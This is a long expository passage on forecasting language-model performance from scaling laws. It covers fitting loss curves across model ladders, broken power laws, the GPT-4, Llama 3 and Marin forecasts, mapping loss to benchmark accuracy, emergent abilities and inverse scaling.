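Poorly trained small models make the fitted curve too steep, so the developer expects a better large model than the run will produce. Suppose a ladder spans a factor of 100 in compute, and bad settings inflate the reducible loss of the smallest models by 10% but don't affect the largest. A straight line through the two ends then has an exponent that is too high by 0.02. At 300 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder, that line forecasts a reducible loss about 11% too low.

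According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Margaret Li and colleagues, 2025) found many published laws hard to reproduce and judged those based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues blame insufficient tuning rather than small size. In their analysis, the error left after trying M combinations of hyperparameter settings shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. If γ is 4, halving the error takes four times as many trials. As models grow, γ drops towards 1, where doubling the trials cuts the error to a quarter. Well-tuned laws held in their tests, but those tests stopped at 268 million parameters, eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit. The results are decent evidence that tiny models follow a law, but much weaker evidence that a developer can extend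 it to a frontier run.

In the same experiments, lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%, while tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and data cut it by 50%.

Using the largest run's batch size throughout the ladder can also make the curve too steep, because the small models get too few updates and end up undertrained. Large runs use big batches to keep many chips busy, and Delphi's largest run processed about 8.4 million tokens per update. At that batch size, the 2.5-billion-token reference run would have had only about 300 updates, instead of the roughly 9,500 it had with its own batch of 64 passages.

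The choice of data points and formula affects the forecast even when every run is sound. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a fit to five small models without an irreducible loss term gave a forecast for a 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Including the term cut the average error on larger models from 22% to 6% in one model family and from 22% to 10% in a version trained on deduplicated text.

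The same paper returned to the recovered Chinchilla data, fitted curves to models with up to 4 billion parameters and used them to forecast the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a simple power law and 0.79% for a curve that could bend. Both figures exclude runs with a loss above 3.15. The data include no learning-rate schedules, so the paper used high loss as a sign that a run had been too short. The cut-off is reasonable, but someone planning a new run can't apply it because they don't yet know the run's loss.

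Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), a Chinchilla fit predicted too high a loss for the largest models, and a learned correction added to the fit left part of that error in place.

### Curves that bend

Caballero and colleagues call their formula with smooth breaks a broken neural scaling law. With a single break, one can write it as

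L = E + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where x is compute or another measure of scale, and d is the place of the break. Far below d, the last bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁, so the curve gets steeper if c₁ is positive and flatter if it is negative. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. More breaks need more brackets, each with three further constants to fit.

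The formula also shows that a break has almost no effect on the loss of runs far below it. With c₁ = 0.1 and f = 0.5, the reducible loss at a hundredth of the break's compute differs from a plain power law by five parts in a million, far less than the noise between runs. At 100 times the break's compute, it is 37% lower than the power law predicts.

The unified neural scaling law extends this formula to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and hyperparameters, with extra terms for overfitting and for badly chosen settings. Caballero and colleagues compared it with older formulas on runs held out from the fit. It had the lowest error on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. The typical errors for language models were roughly as follows:

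| Held-out results | Chinchilla formula | Unified law |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, original Chinchilla data | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| LAMBADA, original Chinchilla data | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Loss, transformers with a constant learning rate | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Loss, recurrent networks with a constant learning rate | 3.1% | 0.5% |

(The transformer is the standard design for language models, and recurrent networks are an alternative.) These are large improvements, and the flexible formula has clearly done more than fit the noise in the points. But they don't show that it can predict a break. The same paper reports a noise-free simulation of a task on which a network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. Even without noise, the formula could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to it. A developer worried about a break needs larger test runs, because making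 small ones more precise won't be enough.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind was for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company could not extensively tune such a large model, so it developed training methods that would behave predictably as models grew. The company then made two kinds of forecast.

To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with an irreducible term. It measured loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. The team made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using its partial results. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", though the report gives only a chart and no error figure.

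To predict ability, OpenAI tested models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. OpenAI averaged the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and found that this average fell roughly as a power law in compute. If a model passes one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, the average is 2.3, the same as for a model that passes both 10% of the time.

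This measure can't be used when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before training ended. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. One possible reason is that the formula lets the pass rate approach 100%, while a real model may keep making occasional mistakes.

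This method required leaving out the hardest problems, but that removed the cases that matter most for safety planning, in which small models always fail and a large one might suddenly succeed. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In this task, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a gamble, given the odds, when the outcome suggests the wrong answer. OpenAI reports no registered forecast for it, but anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

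The loss forecast is still impressive, given an extrapolation distance of at least 10,000. But it is hard to check, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its compute, or the small runs' data. The company said it hoped that registering forecasts before large runs would become a common goal.

### Forecasts made in the open

Researchers outside the large companies now make such forecasts too, and not only for language models. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the procedure to models trained on particle-physics data. For each of 136 combinations of budget and model size, the team tried several learning rates and seeds and kept the best run. It then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

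Marin later registered forecasts for mixture-of-experts models. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The result was within 1% of that, according to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Hall also puts the new recipe's theoretical speed-up over Delphi's at 6.7 times. On the refitted Chinchilla law, that much extra compute would lower the loss at 10²³ FLOP by about 3%, so Delphi's curve would have been a poor guide to a model trained on the new recipe with the same compute, and a change of recipe calls for a new ladder of small runs.

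Marin's largest run so far has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion training tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the team had publicly predicted the model's result on Paloma, a collection of test texts, well before the end of pretraining. A couple of weeks into the run, Hall described it as "lining up with our predictions", which is encouraging but only weak evidence about the final loss. Pretraining finished on November 5, 2026. Dial records that during the run the team changed the mixture of training data and lengthened the passages from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Changes like these make forecasting harder, because a ladder of small runs that leaves them out follows a different recipe.

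## From loss to benchmark scores

Marin's forecasts of loss help a planner only as far as loss predicts what the finished model can do, which is the second premise of the planning argument. Researchers usually test that premise on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Most benchmarks in this research are multiple-choice, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

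Accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss because small models' scores carry little information. With four options per question, guessing scores 25%, and a model can improve a lot without scoring above that. If the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 0.1% to 5%, its loss on that answer falls from 6.9 to 3.0, but it may still give a wrong answer a higher probability. Forecasters therefore often predict a loss first and then convert it into a score.

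### The Llama 3 forecast

Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta took the best model at each of a series of smaller compute budgets and measured that model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. This loss fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and Meta extended the line to the budget of the planned run.

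Meta then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert task loss into accuracy. Such a curve has the form

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the task loss, b the score from guessing, and a the distance from there to the highest reachable score. L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway up the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose b is 25%, a is 75% and k is 10. A model whose loss is 0.5 above the midpoint scores 25.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on a test of a thousand questions. A fit to such models alone could put the midpoint almost anywhere. Meta avoided this problem by adding models from Llama 2, an older family trained with more compute, to the second fit. Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and mixture of training data, so Meta was assuming that a given task loss meant the same accuracy in both families.

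The forecast was slightly below the model's actual score. That is a good result at an extrapolation distance of 3,800, although the published example covers only one benchmark, and the Llama 2 models reduced how far the second curve had to be extrapolated. The forecast is most sensitive to errors in the predicted task loss near the middle of the S-curve. With the numbers above, an error of 0.02 in that loss moves the predicted accuracy by almost 4 percentage points near the midpoint, but by only about 0.1 points where the model scores 25.5%.

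Meta also used forecasts of this kind to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture, predicted how a large model trained on that mixture would perform, and checked the chosen candidate with a larger run. The final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Choosing a mixture is easier than predicting a score, because an error that affects every mixture equally doesn't change their ranking.

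### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Going through task loss may do more harm than good, according to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy on twelve benchmarks directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

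Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores used a very similar formula.

The formula produces an S-shape without a separate curve. If α is 0.2 and a model has a rescaled accuracy of 50%, ten times the compute raises it to 65% and a hundred times to 76%. A tenth of the compute gives 33% and a hundredth gives 18%. The gains per tenfold increase in compute are largest in the middle.

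The team fitted the law to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. It also tried a broken power law and two versions of the two-step method on the same data.

| Method | Mean error in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 |
| Direct broken power law | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 |

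Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors, since the second curve can enlarge any error in the predicted loss. Their comparison somewhat disadvantages the two-step method, because they fitted both steps to the same small runs, without the larger, older models that Meta had used to fit its S-curve. They also extrapolated over a much shorter distance than Meta did. The direct law's error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

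They add that reliable extrapolation begins only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task, so a ladder long enough for one benchmark may be too short for another. The basic formula lets accuracy approach 100%, which is impossible if some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, so they offer a version with a lower ceiling for such cases.

The constants are also specific to the mixture of training data, which in the main runs was web text, code and mathematics. When the team trained models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on eight of the benchmarks still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing, which a forecast from compute alone would not have predicted.

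### Why wrong answers matter

A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives the right answer relative to a few particular wrong ones, whereas task loss depends only on the probability of the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how much less predictable this makes the scores.

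To score a question, the test software takes the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question. It rescales these probabilities so that the options add up to 100%, and counts the answer as correct if the right option has the largest share. Here is an invented question with four options and three models of increasing size:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
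|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 1% | 12% | 15% |
| Probability of the other two together | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 50% | 42% | 61% |
| Scored as | correct | wrong | correct |

A medium-sized model can easily fail a question that a smaller one passed, even if loss on the right answer improves with every increase in size. As a model learns what sort of phrase would fit the question, it gives more probability to every plausible option, including the wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together with compute. But among cases with the same probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

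They measured how closely each score tracked training compute on individual questions, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the probabilities were rescaled to sum to one across the available options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Scoring each answer as simply correct or wrong reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, didn't restore the correlations, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

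These fluctuations need not cancel out over a whole benchmark. For example, two models that both give the right answer a probability of 40% on every four-option question have the same task loss of 0.92. But a model that spreads the remaining 60% evenly over the wrong options gets every question right, while one that puts all 60% on a single wrong option gets every question wrong.

Real models are much less extreme, and Krajewski and colleagues got smooth averages on several of the same benchmarks, including ARC Challenge. With a fixed training recipe, the probabilities of the wrong answers may change regularly enough to keep the averages smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues explain how a score can fail to track loss, but not how often this happens. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question, but have only preliminary evidence that this would work.

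### How often scores follow a simple trend

The best-known estimate comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Using only the published results of an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had tested models on 46 tasks, they examined how accuracy on each task changed with loss. They counted a task as predictable if its accuracy lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

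Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, accuracy fell as loss improved, alternately rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to fit, or showed no trend. Several of these 28 tasks come from benchmarks that developers routinely report.

The trend could also change with the text used to measure loss. Gadre's group had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, another large text collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, the two kinds of model followed the same curve when Lourie, Hu and Cho used loss on C4 text. When they used loss on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, the change of text reversed which training set looked better. This is probably partly because RedPajama contains a lot of computer code,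 which improves a model's loss on code without helping much on these tasks.

They then compared ten tasks that a second research group had also used, and found three with clearly different trends. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the other group's. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options, which should matter if accuracy depends on the wrong answers offered as well as the right one. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second group's results, but those models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. Gadre's models covered a wider range and did show a trend.

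The BoolQ case is a reason to be careful with the 39% figure. Some of the 28 failures may come from using too few models or models that are too similar, and others from the choice of curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho count tasks with a sudden S-shaped rise as failures because such a curve is hard to extrapolate, although the two-step method is designed to fit that shape. The figure also comes from one study's list of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that it describes current practice and that better techniques may overcome the problem. Still, it shows that nobody can assume a simple trend for a new benchmark without checking.

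### Using more than the average loss

Some of the same researchers have since tried to build a better predictor. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a formula with a small neural network, trained on the records of 144 training runs that were each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. The network predicts accuracy for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

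Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues used the true later loss, rather than a forecast, as the input to those curves. It also did well on model families it wasn't trained on, including one with a different kind of architecture, where the S-curves' error was about four times as large as on familiar runs. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

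This partly answers the 39% result, since many tasks that fit no simple formula evidently still have a pattern. However, the network's errors on individual tasks varied widely around the average. Its error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, not far below the 7.0 from always guessing the task's average score. All the tasks were classification tasks, in which a model picks from a set of answers.

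The larger restriction for a planner is that the method needs a run that is already a fifth complete, so it extrapolates only by a factor of five. A laboratory can use such a forecast to stop a disappointing run early, but not to decide whether to build the cluster. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement over the S-curves to the neural predictor and its use of early scores, and about 10% to the token probabilities.

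Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better signal on hard reasoning tasks, where small models may all score close to zero. They gave the model an expert's worked solution and recorded how well it predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the earlier ones. They combined 80 statistics of this kind, such as how often the expert's token was the model's top choice. Some versions gave more weight to rare tokens.

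They tested the method on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six difficult benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The "experts" were three strong AI models. On benchmarks held out from the fit, the method's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking by actual score, where 1 is perfect agreement. For loss on ordinary web text, the correlation was only 0.36. In a separate test that followed individual runs over an 18-fold range of compute, the method's forecasts had roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

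These results are encouraging for the tasks where the older methods have the least information to use. But the 0.81 is for ranking existing models, which is much easier than predicting the score of a model that nobody has trained. The method also needs someone to supply solutions to the tasks, so it can't help with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### When equal loss means equal ability

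Ordinary loss did poorly in that comparison, but the result is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The 18 models came from six families with different training data, and there is good evidence that loss is a fair guide to ability only between models trained on the same data.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different points in training. For each set-up they related loss on general text to loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions, using the formula

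L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where the two E terms are the irreducible losses and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one ingredient at a time. Model size, passage length and optimiser settings made almost no difference to the curve, and the tokenizer made little. Even replacing the standard transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved it only slightly. Changing the training data moved it a lot.

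Two of the Llama-type models, each with 417 million parameters, show the size of the effect. One was trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Both had an average loss of 3.58 over five kinds of general text. On the benchmark answers, the average loss was 4.78 for the C4 model and 4.04 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the losses were 5.33 and 2.24. A Mamba model of nearly the same size, also trained on FineWeb-Edu, had an average benchmark loss of 3.88. It differed from the Llama-type model trained on the same data by 0.16, while the two Llama-type models differed from each other by 0.74.

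The finding is about task loss, so the argument about wrong answers still applies to the step from task loss to accuracy. For example, a Mamba model's task loss on ARC Challenge followed the formula well, although its accuracy never rose above chance. Most of the models were also very small by current standards.

Lourie and colleagues nevertheless rely on the correspondence in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments. They state it more strongly, saying that equal loss gives equal capabilities when the data are the same. Two of them had also written the paper with the 39% result. The two papers are compatible because they address different decisions. A laboratory comparing two architectures on the same data can choose the one with the lower loss and expect it to be at least as able, without knowing what either model will be able to do. It can't use the same reasoning to compare two sets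 of training data, so Lourie and colleagues limit their method to comparisons on the same data.

### Fits across published models

Outsiders who can't afford to train their own series of models at increasing scales can look for patterns in models that others have released. Model families convert compute into ability at very different rates, so a single curve through all of them would fit poorly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by relating compute to a measure of general ability, and that measure to the score being predicted.

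"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzed the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on common benchmarks. It used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in the scores. One quantity, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. Within a family, each of these quantities rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope and starting point of the line differed between families. For a given harder task, a single S-shaped curve could convert the quantities into a score for models of every family.

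In the most striking test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's score on agent benchmarks, which test models on tasks that take many steps. They also predicted some abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly.

But GPT-4's compute was secret, so the forecast started from its scores on simpler benchmarks. The forecast shows that performance on different tasks is correlated, and it can save the cost of a difficult evaluation. To predict the agent score before training a model, a developer would first have to predict the simpler scores from compute, using the line for its own model family, which would add another source of error. The 97% also depends on the benchmarks in the table, and performance on a task unlike any of them might not be predictable from the same few quantities.

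The pattern might also change as training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models. They again fitted an S-shaped curve, but used it to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should stay below, rather than the average score. This boundary is useful to a planner who wants to know what a competent developer could reach, since many released models make poor use of their compute. The models had been trained further after pretraining, so the boundary describes finished products better than a pretraining curve would.

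To test whether the boundary holds over time, they divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% | Stable |
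| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many new models scored above the boundary.

"Stable" has a narrow meaning here. Each later period lasted only three months, and the checks covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so they don't test extrapolation to larger models. Accounting for compute also improved coverage less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped boundary missed its intended coverage by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

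Differences between benchmarks matter more than the averages when setting a compute threshold or a budget. On MMLU-Pro, models straight out of pretraining already scored close to the boundary, so pretraining compute accounts for most of the attainable score. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, they scored far below the boundary. Much of the final score on those benchmarks came from later training, so an estimate of the score attainable with 10²⁴ FLOP goes out of date as that training improves.

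## Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities show no trend in small models and then appear in a large one. Arithmetic in GPT-3 is the standard example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect this.

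Researchers call this emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the smaller models' scores. On a chart, the score stays near chance up to some amount of compute, then climbs well above chance.

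People discussing emergence often conflate three claims: that the score jumped, that the underlying skill jumped, and that nobody predicted it. But a score can jump while the skill grows steadily, and someone who knows what to measure may predict a jump. Planners care most about prediction, but whether they can predict a jump depends partly on how the skill is changing.

### The reported jumps

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including these:

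| Ability | Model family | Compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Gains from step-by-step reasoning on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Above-chance scores on MMLU | Chinchilla | 5 × 10²³ | 70 billion |
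| Above-chance scores on Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. Experts had therefore misjudged both the cause of the flat scores and the prospects for improvement.

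The amount of compute at which an ability appears can differ between models, so the amounts in the table are not fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while the much larger GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason. The charts also have few points, and the two largest PaLM models differ about tenfold in compute, so a rise between them that looks sudden could have been quite gradual.

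### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. An arithmetic test usually gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n tokens right with probability pⁿ.

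Suppose the answers are ten tokens long, and each of six models has half the loss per token of the next smaller one:

| Model | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
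| 6 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The second model would need about 3,000 questions to get one right, and the first about 9 million. Both would probably score zero on a 500-question test, so the score would seem to jump suddenly from zero. But the negative logarithm of the last column is ten times the loss, so it also halves at every step. A forecaster who measured models 2, 3 and 4 precisely enough could predict the score of model 6. OpenAI used the same transformation to forecast GPT-4's programming scores.

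Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. These methods are common, so some of that concentration would arise anyway. Stronger evidence came from Google's LaMDA models, where several jumps disappeared when the team rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, which gives partial credit.

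The paper claims only that some reported jumps are artefacts of scoring. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found that loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks fell while the scores stayed flat. They pointed out that they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would rise.

Smoother scoring also doesn't make a partly right answer useful. Model 3 in the table gets two thirds of its tokens right, but someone who needs correct sums would have to throw away 98% of its answers. For that person, the difference between models 3 and 6 is a real jump in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people want, and that people's own judgements may have thresholds. A smoother score is better for a forecaster to extrapolate, but the forecaster still has to convert the result back into the score that users care about.

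### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Long answers can't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss of more than 30 models, all trained on the same data, with their scores on twelve benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

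The team then rescored the two exams with smoother measures. The probability that models gave to the right option still began to rise only at the same loss threshold. The Brier score, on which lower is better, improved earlier. But models whose loss was still above the threshold scored no better than 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options 25%. Their early improvement probably came only from becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

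Once someone has found such a threshold, a scaling law can estimate the compute needed to cross it. But Du and colleagues found theirs by examining trained models, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer. What the models learned at that point is also unclear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. If this is right, a model's knowledge of law or medicine may have been growing steadily before it showed up in the exam scores. That explanation doesn't cover the word problems, where models write out their answers, but Du and colleagues did not rescore those with a smoother measure.

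Small models provide more direct evidence that skills can jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the text. The probability of the right token, a smooth measure, stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same moment, several attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, began to focus on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could.

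The timing was partly random. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and above. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained hundreds of small networks on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, runs that differed only in their random seed split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when they measured loss instead of exact answers. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew.

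If large models behave the same way, a chart with one run per size will show a jump wherever a run happens to succeed. Forecasters should then predict the probability of success, which changes more smoothly. But estimating this probability requires many runs, and a laboratory usually trains its largest model once.

The textbook-style survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure or the mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that some are real transitions. That fits the evidence here. The survey lists as an open problem whether anyone can use small models to forecast the threshold for these transitions.

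### Trends that reverse

A forecast can also get the direction of change wrong. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes 11 sets of tasks, collected through a public contest, on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One cause was an easier task hidden inside the real one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives the example of an MMLU question that asks where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". Models will do worse on this question as they learn more physics but still overlook the negation, then improve once they are large enough to take it into account.

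*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores on 6 of the 11 tasks from the contest began to rise again in large enough models. GPT-4's success on Hindsight Neglect was a reversal of this kind. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) still finds inverse scaling on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the questions in the benchmarks it examines.

An average score can also stay flat because opposite trends cancel out. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and compared the results of 56 models. Before the overall score began to rise sharply, gains on easy questions roughly offset losses on hard ones. Later, scores on both trended upwards. Some of the early divergence comes from the sorting, because Wu and Lo defined hard questions as those on which the smaller models did badly. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions,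 using only models below the point where the sharp rise began, and predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve did. But they used the full results to locate that point, and someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which models were below it.

### Why average loss gives no warning

Ganguli and colleagues argue that a language model's loss can fall smoothly even when its abilities are surprising. They compare loss to climate and abilities to weather, since seasonal averages are much easier to predict than the temperature on a particular day. Any one task accounts for a tiny part of what the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves.

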